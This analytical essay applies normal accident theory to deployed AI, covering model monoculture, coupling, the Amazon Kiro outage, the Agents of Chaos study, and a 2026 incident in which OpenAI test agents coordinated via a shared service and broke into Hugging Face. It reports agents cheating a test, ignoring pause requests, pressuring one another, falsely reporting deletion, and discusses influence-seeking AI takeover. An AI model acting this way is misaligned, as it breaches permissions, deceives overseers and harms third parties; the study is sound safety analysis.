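Where many people use copies of one model, deployed AI is clearly a monoculture. Separately trained models are only partly similar, and test results are an uncertain guide to how often they would fail at the same moment.

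One reason is that Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong. Two models that each fail on 10 per cent of questions could both fail on anywhere from none to 10 per cent of them. The 60 per cent figure measures how similar the models' shared mistakes are, not how often they happen. On the larger leaderboard, the models gave different wrong answers in most of these cases. Different mistakes can partly cancel out in a market, where one agent buys too much and another sells too much. But if every system fails to block a cyberattack, the attack gets through even if each system made a different mistake.

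The format of a test can also create agreement between models. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, examined 24 models and found that the largest pattern in their errors, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters, which has no equivalent in most real work. One small model accounted for most of this pattern.

Timing matters more, because a test gives every model the same question, while systems in use receive different tasks at different times. A shared weakness will therefore usually show up as scattered errors. It causes a simultaneous failure only if something triggers it in many systems at once, as the new fungus did in American corn. For AI systems, the trigger could be a false news story, a provider's update or an attacker who has found an input that makes several models fail.

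Market conditions can weaken or preserve agreement between AI systems. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a simulation of a freight market, agents agreed almost completely on the first day. Their choices then changed prices, capacity and ratings, and the market's rules determined whether the agreement lasted. However, the paper also cites experiments in which language models kept making similar choices even when they would have earned more by differing, whereas people in the same position learned to differ.

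AI systems can also be similar in ways that a test of their answers doesn't measure. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that AI coding assistants seem to be making programmers' style and implementation more uniform, while programmers' general approaches to a problem remain varied. If the assistants steer thousands of projects towards the same software library, a flaw in that library will affect all of them, even if the rest of their code is different and correct.

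## How tightly coupled are AI systems today?

Writers who have placed AI on Perrow's grid agree that it is complex but disagree about its coupling. In *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'* (2018), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas called many AI applications complex and tightly coupled. He made an exception for applications whose output goes to a human organisation that acts on it slowly. If a ministry takes months to turn a model's forecast into policy, for example, officials have time to notice that the forecast makes no sense.

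Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, judged that AI was complex but still loosely coupled, because few systems fed one model's output into another. This placed AI with universities on the grid. They predicted that future models would become tightly coupled, like nuclear reactors, as developers connected them to one another and to other machines. The essay isn't wholly consistent on this point, since it also describes many language applications as chains of models that pass errors along.

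Their case that AI systems are complex is stronger. Machine translation used to run in several separate steps, and checks on each step could stop an error from reaching the next. A single neural network now does the whole job without those checks, and what happens inside it is hard to interpret.

Bianchi and colleagues also add two properties to Perrow's axes. The first is availability, since almost anyone can run an AI model, while few organisations can build a reactor. The second is incompleteness, meaning that a model works only up to a certain level of accuracy and may fail on cases unlike its training data. Neither property makes a system tightly coupled. Availability increases the number of places where an accident could happen, but not how far each one would spread. Incompleteness makes small failures common, but they stay small if the surrounding system has enough slack.

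The essay also said that AI systems could not yet start on tasks they weren't designed for. That view was reasonable in early 2023 but plainly out of date by July 2026.

### Three uses on Perrow's scale

Leveson and colleagues objected to giving a whole industry one place on the grid, and the objection is even stronger for AI. The same model can answer a question for someone who then thinks it over, or it can send commands straight to a machine. Perrow's marks of tight coupling give different results for three present uses:

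| Mark of tight coupling | Chatbot whose answers a person reads | Coding agent that can change live systems | Large group of agents that exchange messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing cannot wait | No, the reader can take time | Partly: people can pause the agent, but its changes take effect at once | Partly: people can pause the agents, but one message can redirect many of them |
| Steps have a fixed order | No | Partly: tests should come before release | No |
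| Only one method works | No, the reader can look elsewhere | No, engineers can work by hand | No, agents can try many methods |
| Little is spare | Rarely | Depends on the system it changes | No, one agent can replace another |
| Only built-in buffers help | No, the reader can improvise | Mostly: permissions, reviews, backups | Mostly: isolation, monitoring, time limits |

A chatbot with an attentive reader is loosely coupled by every criterion. The reader provides the slack, so it disappears when people copy answers without reading them or when software acts on the answers directly. Bianchi and colleagues give the example of children who ordered toys without their parents' knowledge through Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, which was directly linked to a means of payment.

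Their remedy for such cases is a confirmation screen. Requiring a car's language model to ask the driver before it does anything to the brakes or the steering loosens the coupling, but only as long as someone has time to consider each request. If a coding agent proposes 100 changes a day and each takes ten minutes to check, the checks take almost 17 hours. A single reviewer must then either delay most of the changes or approve them unread, and approving them unread removes the slack that the screen provides.

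Coding agents that can change live systems are more tightly coupled than chatbots, because nobody has to read their output before it takes effect. The remaining buffers are those engineers set up beforehand, as in a reactor. But a reactor keeps producing decay heat after it is shut down, while someone who is unsure what an agent is doing can usually stop it, and the danger then doesn't keep growing while people work out what went wrong. Stopping the agent helps less if it has already damaged something that others rely on, or if they have come to depend on the agent itself.

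Groups of AI agents fit Perrow's criteria for tight coupling less neatly. They are loosely coupled in their own work, since the group can carry on if one agent stops or one method fails. The same flexibility makes them harder to contain, because agents that cannot do something one way can try another. Information can also pass between agents without a person reading it, so a group that absorbs its own failures well can still spread a harmful idea quickly.

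### Outages at Amazon

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that two months earlier, engineers at Amazon's cloud business had let Kiro, the company's coding agent, make changes to a live system. According to the newspaper's sources, Kiro decided to delete and rebuild an environment, and customers lost the use of one service for 13 hours.

Amazon confirms the interruption but blames user error. It says the engineer had wider permissions than expected, and that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. The service helped customers track their spending. Amazon says it went down in only one region, while computing, storage and databases kept working.

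The two accounts are compatible. Kiro normally requests approval before it acts, so Amazon had built in a buffer, but the permissions removed it. Whether the engineer or the agent made the mistake matters less for coupling than the fact that nobody checked the decision before it took effect. Amazon later required a second person to review access to live systems, which restored some slack.

In March, the newspaper described an internal Amazon briefing that listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of outages in its shopping business. Amazon replied that only one of those incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved code written by AI. Neither side compared the failure rate of AI-assisted changes with that of other changes, so it is unclear whether the tools make outages more common.

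### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when AI agents deal with many people and with one another. They gave six agents email accounts, access to a chat server, persistent memory and wide freedom to run commands on virtual machines. Four agents used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents fail.

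The paper describes eleven cases, one of which is mostly an example of successful cooperation, and five more attempts that the agents resisted. The team wanted to prove that certain failures could happen, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often they would.

Most of the failures involved one agent. Agents obeyed strangers, and one agent handed over a list of 124 emails. Others gave away private data, accepted an impostor as their owner, or started endless background processes. One agent disabled its own email program to protect a stranger's secret and claimed the secret was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox. A false report like this adds to interactive complexity because the owner has a wrong picture of the system, as the operators at Three Mile Island did.

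A few cases show how problems could spread between agents. When a researcher told two agents to keep answering each other, they did so for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, or roughly 45,000 words, so the loop was slow and cost little. Another researcher persuaded an agent to adopt a set of rules that the researcher could later change. The agent then removed people from the chat server, tried to talk another agent into shutting down, and shared the rules with a third agent without being asked. In a test after the two weeks, an impostor had an agent email a false accusation to all its contacts, and recipients began asking questions within minutes.

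There were also barriers to spread. One agent refused to post a message designed to pass harmful instructions to other agents. When an agent tried to teach another how to download research papers, its first instructions failed because their machines had different software. The agents needed several exchanges to find a method that worked. Such differences could also hinder the spread of a harmful practice.

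The agents in the study also rarely acted unless a person prompted them, and their scheduled tasks often failed to run. Some of the slack therefore came from bugs, which developers are trying to fix.

### The Hugging Face incident

Much stronger evidence of coupling between agents comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, also took part.

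The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The blogger Dubach gives the day Hugging Face cut off access.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note for other agents on a service they share |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices such messages and some forbidden internet access |
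| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the activity, but they advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The shared service breaks down under the agents' activity and OpenAI takes it offline |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes testing, and agents set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible |
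| 19 July | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in, tells Hugging Face and blocks the test |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the remaining work on this family of models |

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they shared a service for installing software, which became an unplanned channel between them. Perrow lists dependence on one shared part among the features that make a system complex.

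Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research found that more than 50 agents had joined the new board within a few hours of its first message (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it to send over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

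These figures are approximate. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and analysed much of the material using AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential details, though the investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions except where noted.

#### How closely did the agents depend on one another?

One agent had a large influence on the rest. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Wijk and colleagues checked the records of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had received work that traced back to this agent. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17 to 48 per cent.

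Agents also put time pressure on one another. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it doubted whether it was allowed to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. No physical process required this haste, but the pressure the agents created made the system behave for a while as if it could not safely wait.

The group was still far from fully coordinated. Some agents ignored requests to pause and interfered with others' work. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and only a small minority ever used the board. Many of those that did were stuck. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some of the unsolved tasks were impossible because of unintended faults in the test. The unsolved tasks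 were thus a common cause that gave many agents a reason to look for help at the same time, and the board allowed them to act together.

Most of the agents had already obtained the answer they needed by cheating, but they kept going because they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their results. An odd test, a shared service and a very persistent model had combined in a way that OpenAI had not planned for. This resembles a system accident, although it is disputable whether a deliberate break-in counts as an accident.

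#### Was there any slack?

OpenAI had more than two months between the first note and the alert that led to its investigation. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company failed to act on several warning signs. Its repairs in early July wiped the message board, but only as a side effect. The leaders who handled that episode didn't know what the board meant, even though another team had noticed such messages in May.

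The coupling was therefore loose at first and tight later. Between 12 May and 7 July, people could have paused the tests while they investigated and lost little by doing so. From 8 July, the agents needed about three days to get from a new message board to the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's alert came eight days after the agents entered those systems and six days after Hugging Face had shut them out. On 17 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

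#### How far did the damage spread?

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of source code, according to OpenAI's technical report. According to an account included in Bruce Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently connected with the tests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data or on how its products worked.

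This was a serious break-in but not a disaster, and the limited harm is weak evidence that the barriers were good. The agents had administrator-level control of part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, so they could probably have done more damage. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's later report, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". If so, the harm stayed small partly because doing damage would not have helped with the task. The incident is also a poor guide to OpenAI's commercial products, which have safeguards that the tests left out.

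All the agents in the attack belonged to OpenAI. They used accounts and services at other companies, but OpenAI and the outside investigators do not describe any other company's AI agents taking part. In the laboratory study, agents on different models were on separate chat servers, so the problems that spread between agents did not cross from one developer's model to another's. Problems could still spread between different companies' agents, but these cases do not demonstrate it. Within OpenAI, agents on two different models used the same message board, so running on different models was not enough to keep them apart.

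## How does the argument get from accidents to catastrophe?

Most of the failures described so far were local or short-lived. Three Mile Island ruined one reactor, and the 2003 blackout was over within days in most places. An existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, would have to be far larger and irreversible. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, distinguishes it from a catastrophe in a looser sense, such as an event that kills several million people. Chin also complains that writers on AI risk have rarely set out, step by step, how today's systems could threaten humanity.

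### Five premises

Normal accident theory supplies only a starting point, that complex and tightly coupled AI systems will sometimes fail in ways nobody foresaw. To get from there to an existential catastrophe, the argument needs five premises:

1. **Dependence:** AI runs systems that people cannot do without, such as power, food distribution or armed forces.
2. **Joint failure:** Many of these systems fail together, because they share a weakness or because one failure causes the next.
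3. **Speed:** The failures do their damage before people can stop them.
4. **Permanence:** People cannot recover what they lose.
5. **Global harm:** The damage reaches all or nearly all of humanity.

Any of these can be true without the others. For example, the CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million computers before anyone could react, but technicians had nearly all of them working again within ten days.

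A chain of premises is less likely to be true than any single premise in it. If each of five premises has a 50 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 3 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is about 59 per cent. However, this is the chance of one route to catastrophe, and there may be several. Ten independent routes with a 3 per cent chance each would give a total chance of about 26 per cent. Most real routes assume that society depends heavily on AI, so they are not independent, and the total could be well below that.

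Four accounts of catastrophe contain some version of this argument. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, start from Perrow's theory. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, describes a cascade of automation failures during a crisis. Manheim's fragile world hypothesis concerns the complexity of technology in general. The philosopher Adam Bales argues that separate harms from AI could combine into a catastrophe (Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*). They differ in which premises they argue for and in how much they claim:

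| | Hendrycks and colleagues, on accidents | Christiano | Manheim | Bales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Assume it | Assumes it | Argues for it, for technology in general | Assumes it |
| Joint failure | Assume it | Argues for it | Argues for it | Argues instead that different harms worsen one another |
| Speed | Assume it | Assumes it | Argues instead that technology outruns the ability to go back | Argues instead that the harms weaken society's response |
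| Permanence | Argue for it in the case of leaked models | Argues for it from the systems' goals | Argues for it in part | Argues for it, but calls this speculative |
| Global harm | Assume it | Assumes it | Argues for it from global supply chains | Argues for it, but calls this speculative |
| Claim | Accidents are inevitable, catastrophes are possible | This is what failure would probably look like if alignment fails | Collapse is almost certain if the assumptions hold | Catastrophe is plausible |

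### Keeping accidents small

Hendrycks and colleagues use Perrow to argue that if accidents in complex systems are inevitable, AI developers should make sure that accidents don't grow into catastrophes, as well as trying to eliminate them. In one of their examples, a maintenance tag at Three Mile Island covered the lights showing the position of a feedwater valve, so the operators did not notice that the valve was closed.

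People who make this argument expect AI to be harder to make safe than a nuclear reactor. Reactor engineers work from a well-established theory and test components to extremes, while even the people who build deep learning systems do not fully understand them. Serious flaws can also stay hidden for a long time. Researchers found a weakness in KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than people do, and amateurs who knew about the weakness could beat the program consistently.

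This is a good argument that AI accidents will happen, but we can infer little from it about how large they will be. The paper describes how OpenAI researchers once accidentally reversed the sign of a reward and, overnight, trained a model that was meant to be helpful to write hateful and sexually explicit text. The paper reports no harm beyond the text itself. For a mistake like that to become a disaster, the model would have to be running something important, and people would have to fail to notice the mistake in time.

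Hendrycks and colleagues give one reason an accident might be permanent. A model is a file, so if a dangerous one leaks, others can copy it and its developer cannot recall every copy. But a leak does no harm until someone misuses the model or it acts dangerously on its own. Elsewhere in the paper, they argue that competition will push companies and armed forces to hand more work to AI, and that automated warfare could escalate before people can intervene. Those arguments support the premises about dependence and speed, though they are based on rivalry rather than on Perrow's work.

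Some of the paper's historical examples don't show that accidents are inevitable. Perrow considered two of them, Challenger and Chernobyl, avoidable. The paper attributes another, a 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet military laboratory that killed at least 66 people, to a procedural failure and poor maintenance. These cases do show that disasters can happen without much competitive pressure, and they support the paper's advice to build a strong safety culture.

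The paper also recommends several layers of defence, backups, and looser coupling between components. Dung and Mai, two researchers at German universities, point out that layered defences against AI failures work only to the extent that the layers don't fail together. Using one AI model to check a similar one risks joint failure. The premise about joint failure therefore applies to the safeguards as well as the systems they protect.

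### A cascade during a crisis

Christiano's argument starts with training, which tries out a huge number of variants of a model and keeps the ones that score well. Some variants might seek influence for its own sake, and these would score well because doing a job well is a good way to gain influence. Christiano does not know how often training would produce such systems. If it did produce them, tests of good behaviour might only select the ones that are best at appearing harmless.

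At first such systems would be useful, and people would rely on them more and more. Occasionally one would fail conspicuously, as when an automated company disappears with its customers' money. People would fix these small failures as they arose, so they might never have a medium-sized disaster to warn them of a larger one.

Eventually, society would be unable to recover from what Christiano calls a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail at once. He expects the decisive failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because a crisis sets off failures and makes recovery harder. Suppose a country could recover from losing 60 per cent of its automated systems in peacetime, but only 30 per cent during a war. If 40 per cent failed at once, the country would survive in peacetime but not in wartime. A long record of recovering from failures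 in peacetime would not reveal this wartime vulnerability.

The cascade would spread because AI systems work best in conditions like those they were trained on. A shock would take a few systems outside those conditions. Their failures would move conditions further from what the other systems were trained on, so those would start to fail too, and frightened people would add mistakes of their own. The protective relays in the 2003 blackout failed in a similar way when they responded to an unfamiliar overload as if it were a short circuit.

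Christiano distinguishes his scenario from a normal accident, after which people can clear up and rebuild. In his scenario, powerful influence-seeking systems would remain, and people would probably be unable to get rid of them. The loss is permanent, in his account, because of what the systems are trying to do. Tight coupling could explain why the systems failed together, but not why society never recovered.

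The essay presents this as a likely form of failure if researchers do not solve intent alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their makers want. Christiano gives no probability for the cascade and says that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be unlikely. In the discussion below the essay, he adds that his median outcome is that people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. *Dynamical models of AI governability*, a post from the AI research group EleutherAI, presents a quantitative model of human oversight that includes two failures Christiano describes, the spread of influence-seeking systems and a slower loss of control. The group says it knows of no earlier quantitative model of human oversight that includes both.

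#### Who would gain from a collapse?

In a comment on Christiano's essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that the most influential AI systems would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police one another and strengthen the safeguards. He compared the scenario to every world leader launching a coup at the same moment. The fact that society might not recover from such coups does not make them likely.

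Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that a system might still gain more from a catastrophe than from obeying the rules, for instance if it expected people to take back its influence later. Dai also doubted that the systems would need to coordinate closely, since many Chinese military commanders became warlords in the same period without close coordination. Ngo answered that it depended on whether enough systems could work together against those that opposed them. He thought this would be difficult if each had about as much power as a company has now, but fairly easy if each had as much as a country.

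Ngo's objection is strong against a deliberate collapse but weaker against an accidental one. FirstEnergy had plenty to lose from the 2003 blackout but failed to prevent it because its operators did not know what was happening. AI systems with a stake in stability could likewise miss the start of a cascade. But they would have reason to help with repairs after a purely accidental cascade, which would make permanent damage harder to explain.

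When Ngo reread the essay about a year later, he found it too vague and lowered his confidence in the scenario. The essay does not distinguish recoverable shocks from unrecoverable ones, which is a serious gap because a cascade that society can recover from is not an existential catastrophe, however large. The essay also does not say whether AI would need to control armies or basic infrastructure, or how well AI systems would have to cooperate to stop people from shutting them down one by one.

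Tobias Baumann asked why AI would make matters worse, since companies and other organisations already seek influence and people usually keep them in check to some degree. Christiano replied that machine learning largely consists of trying many things and doing more of whatever works. This explains why AI might pursue measurable goals more forcefully than organisations do, but not why the usual checks would fail. The essay gives a better explanation of that, which is that checks work only as long as the people or systems applying them understand more than the systems they are checking. Christiano expects AI to eventually understand more than people do.

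### Harms that build up

Manheim and Bales both describe catastrophes in which society gradually becomes less able to withstand trouble. These catastrophes can begin without a sudden cascade of AI failures.

Manheim builds on an image from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compared inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls are white or grey, representing inventions with good or mixed effects. A black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. Manheim adds that the white and grey balls could be enough to do this, because useful technologies accumulate and come to depend on one another. A farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and it could often borrow from its neighbours. A modern farm may need satellite navigation, specialised chips and remote servers. If the servers holding a dairy farm's records fail, the farmer might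 not know what feed is in stock or what to order.

Manheim says three things must be true for this to end in collapse. People must have no simpler systems to fall back on. Failures must be rare enough for systems to grow beyond what anyone can maintain or replace. And the failures must either trigger one another or come from a shared cause. He thinks several large systems are extremely unlikely to fail at the same time unless this last condition holds.

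He also argues that companies will spend too little on preventing such failures. A company can lose no more than its own value, even if its failure costs everyone else far more. Suppose a company worth $1 billion has a 1 per cent chance of a failure that would bankrupt it and cost society $20 billion in total. Removing that risk is worth $10 million to the company but $200 million to society.

Manheim thinks moderate spending on safety could even backfire, because if failures become rarer but remain possible, systems will grow larger and more closely connected before the next one. This can happen, but not always. Commercial aviation has made crashes very rare, and a crash still usually destroys only one aircraft, because the industry did not connect its aircraft in a way that would make them crash together.

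Ecosystems are a possible counterexample because they are also complex and closely connected, yet often recover well. Manheim's explanation is that many species can do the same job in an ecosystem, whereas engineers remove duplication to save money, and their backups are often copies with the same faults. Competition between companies could provide some variety, but he doubts it provides enough. He cites a study of consumer goods, health care and manufacturing companies, which found that 12 to 13 per cent of their direct suppliers depended on the same suppliers one step further back. Rivals can also share a flaw without sharing a supplier. Spectre and related security flaws affected processors from different makers because the processors all used the same technique to run faster.

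Manheim's hypothesis does not depend on AI, which would only be one more layer of technology for other systems to rely on. He sets no date for the collapse and treats his assumptions as plausible, not proven. His argument for collapse is more convincing than his argument that it would be permanent, because even if survivors could not restart the old factories, they might still be able to build something simpler.

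#### When one harm makes the next one worse

Bales models the catastrophe as a polycrisis, a set of crises that are worse together than they would be separately. He rules out several of the most dramatic possibilities by assuming that no single actor comes to dominate the world in the coming decades, that change is slow enough for people to deal with, at least with the help of AI tools, and that no AI agent pursues its goals without limit. He also assumes that AI becomes much more capable and that the economy and armed forces come to rely on it.

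AI could then cause several kinds of harm, including cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and the spread of biological weapons. Bales's central claim is that these would do much more harm together than the sum of what each would do alone, because some would weaken society's ability to deal with the rest. Unemployment and inequality could lead to unrest. Disinformation could make it harder to agree on a response, and rich people might have little reason to act if they could buy protection for themselves. Repeated emergencies could exhaust institutions, just as Covid-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks.

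Suppose, for example, that a society can deal with 10 units of trouble a year, and AI causes four problems of 4 units each every year. Any one of them alone would do no lasting damage, but together they come to 16 units, so 6 go unaddressed. If each unaddressed unit reduces the next year's capacity by half a unit, the shortfall grows to 9 in the second year and 13.5 in the third, even though the problems have not grown. But if the society responds to its first bad year by adding 9 units of capacity, enough to replace the 3 it has lost and cover the 6 it lacked, the crisis ends.

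Bales recognises that harms can also limit one another. A dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation, and AI might help to defend computers more than it helps to attack them. He sets these possibilities aside to explore how things could go severely wrong, much as NASA studies possible failures before a mission. This is a reasonable way to find dangers, but it cannot show how likely they are. Bales claims only that the scenario is plausible enough to deserve further study.

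Bales suggests three ways in which a polycrisis could do permanent damage. A small group could gain lasting control over everyone else, people could gradually hand the important decisions to AI, or AI systems could seize power from a society too weak to resist. He can consistently allow extreme concentrations of power to develop later, because he excludes them only from the starting point. But the polycrisis then becomes an existential catastrophe only through a further change, and he has to argue separately that this change would last.

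### What stopped earlier cascades?

Past cascades ended because they met barriers such as borders between systems, deliberate firebreaks, spare capacity and human intervention. The argument that a local accident could become a global one therefore depends partly on whether AI removes those barriers.

AI weakens some of the barriers that stop a failure from spreading. The 2003 blackout stopped at stronger neighbouring grids, and distance alone protects most of the world from a power failure in Ohio, but not from a fault in an AI model that customers in many countries use. If Trout and colleagues are right that more than 80 per cent of deployments depend on three providers, a fault at one of them could reach a large share of users at once. The barriers between providers remain, although they help less when different providers' models make similar mistakes. Even the Hugging Face incident is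 not known to have drawn in other companies' agents.

Firebreaks are barriers that engineers build on purpose, such as limits on what an agent can reach. Using AI does not remove them, and engineers can add more. But a barrier that would contain a broken program may not contain an agent that looks for a way around it, as OpenAI's failure to keep its agents apart shows. Firebreaks can also fail when nothing is trying to get past them, as Microsoft's did in the Exchange Online outage.

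AI could affect idle capacity most, because companies often adopt it to save labour. Suppose AI does 80 per cent of the work in an office, and the remaining staff can do only the other 20 per cent. If the AI fails, they face five times as much work as they can handle. A company could avoid this by keeping its old staff and procedures, but it would save much less money. AI can also add capacity, since a company with enough computers can start extra copies of a model within minutes. Extra copies help if demand rises suddenly, but not if the fault is in the model.

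People can stop a cascade only if they understand what is happening and can respond before the failure spreads too far. *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a recorded talk by Christiano, argues that a world run by large numbers of fast, specialised AI systems would become hard for people to understand. But AI might also help people understand complicated systems. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators had about an hour in which they could have prevented the wider blackout, and a failed alarm hindered them more than a shortage of time. A reliable AI monitor might have given them the warning they needed.

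Even if AI removed every border, a worldwide failure would not necessarily be a catastrophe. Exchange Online failed around the world for almost a day before Microsoft restored it. A worldwide failure of food distribution that lasted for months, however, could kill enormous numbers of people. AI could cause one only if nearly every country depended on it to move food and too few people still had the lorries, records and skills to do the work without it.

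## Would an AI-driven failure outrun the people who could stop it?

People who argue that AI is too fast to control can mean that a system acts quickly, that a fault spreads quickly to other systems, or that society adopts the technology quickly. A trading program acts within milliseconds, but if it fails on a computer with no access to a market, the fault does not spread. The 1970 corn blight took months to spread through a crop that farmers had adopted over most of a decade. Much of the dispute comes from treating evidence about one kind of speed as evidence about another.

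Financial markets provide some of the best evidence about fast action because computers there have long traded faster than people can follow, and regulators have reconstructed some of the failures in detail.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices fell by 5 or 6 per cent within minutes and then rebounded almost as quickly. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission investigated. *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the summary of their report.

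Prices were already falling that day because of the debt crisis in Europe. The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. By 14:30, waiting orders to buy it had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

At 14:32, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against losses on shares it owned. The company set the program to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using people as well as programs.

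Many of the first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and resell within moments. They rarely hold more than a few thousand contracts, so at 14:41 they began to sell heavily. Their trading raised the volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. Volume can rise even when no new investor wants to buy, because traders can pass the same contracts back and forth. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the fund's rule requires it to sell 900 in the next. If traders then resell to one another until the volume reaches 40,000 a minute, the rule requires it to sell 3,600.

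The futures price fell about 3 per cent in the four minutes from 14:41. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which pushed share prices down too. Between 14:45:13 and 14:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The futures price dropped another 1.7 per cent in those seconds, and waiting buy orders fell to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning.

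At 14:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. The fund's program kept selling until about 14:51, as prices climbed.

Individual shares took longer to recover. Many firms had programmed their trading systems to stop after a sharp price move so that staff could check the data and the risks. Some firms then withdrew from the market, and others traded by hand but could not keep up with a nearly tenfold increase in volume. Each firm's caution was sensible, but so many withdrew at once that some sellers found no real buyers. Their orders were matched with placeholder quotes, which dealers set far from the market price to meet their obligation to quote. Shares traded for as little as a penny and as much as $100,000.

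By about 15:00, most prices were back to normal. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades whose prices were at least 60 per cent away from their 14:40 level.

The fund had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, less than half the net sales by investors of its kind. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined every E-Mini trade that day and found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. These traders and the other short-term dealers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. As with the Mars Polar Lander, the main parts worked as designed, and the harm came from how they affected one another.

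### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a fault in its software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to one missed server.

In the days before, Knight had installed new code in stages on the eight servers that sent its orders to market. A technician missed one of them, and nobody checked. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that signaled to the function when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on the old function.

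When the market opened, seven servers handled orders correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders without counting how many had gone through. Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Knight's staff looked for the fault while the system was still trading at high speed. In one attempt to fix it, they spread the fault from one server to eight by removing the new code from the seven servers that worked, which then began to run the old function too.

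They also had time to prevent it. From 8:01, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the disabled function. Staff did not generally read such messages, and nobody acted on them.

Once trading began, an automatic limit would have been far more useful than an employee who reacted quickly. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. Knight's positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average that morning, so a working limit could have stopped the system almost at once. Installing the software in stages gave no protection, because the fault could appear in live trading only when customers began using the new service on 1 August.

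### What a pause needs

Stop orders are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. They can cause a cascade, because each sale may push the price down to the level that triggers the next. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that the Chicago exchange guards against this by halting trading for five seconds if a chain of stop orders would move the E-Mini by more than six points. Traders can still place, change or cancel orders during the halt, and the market reopens with an auction, as it does each morning.

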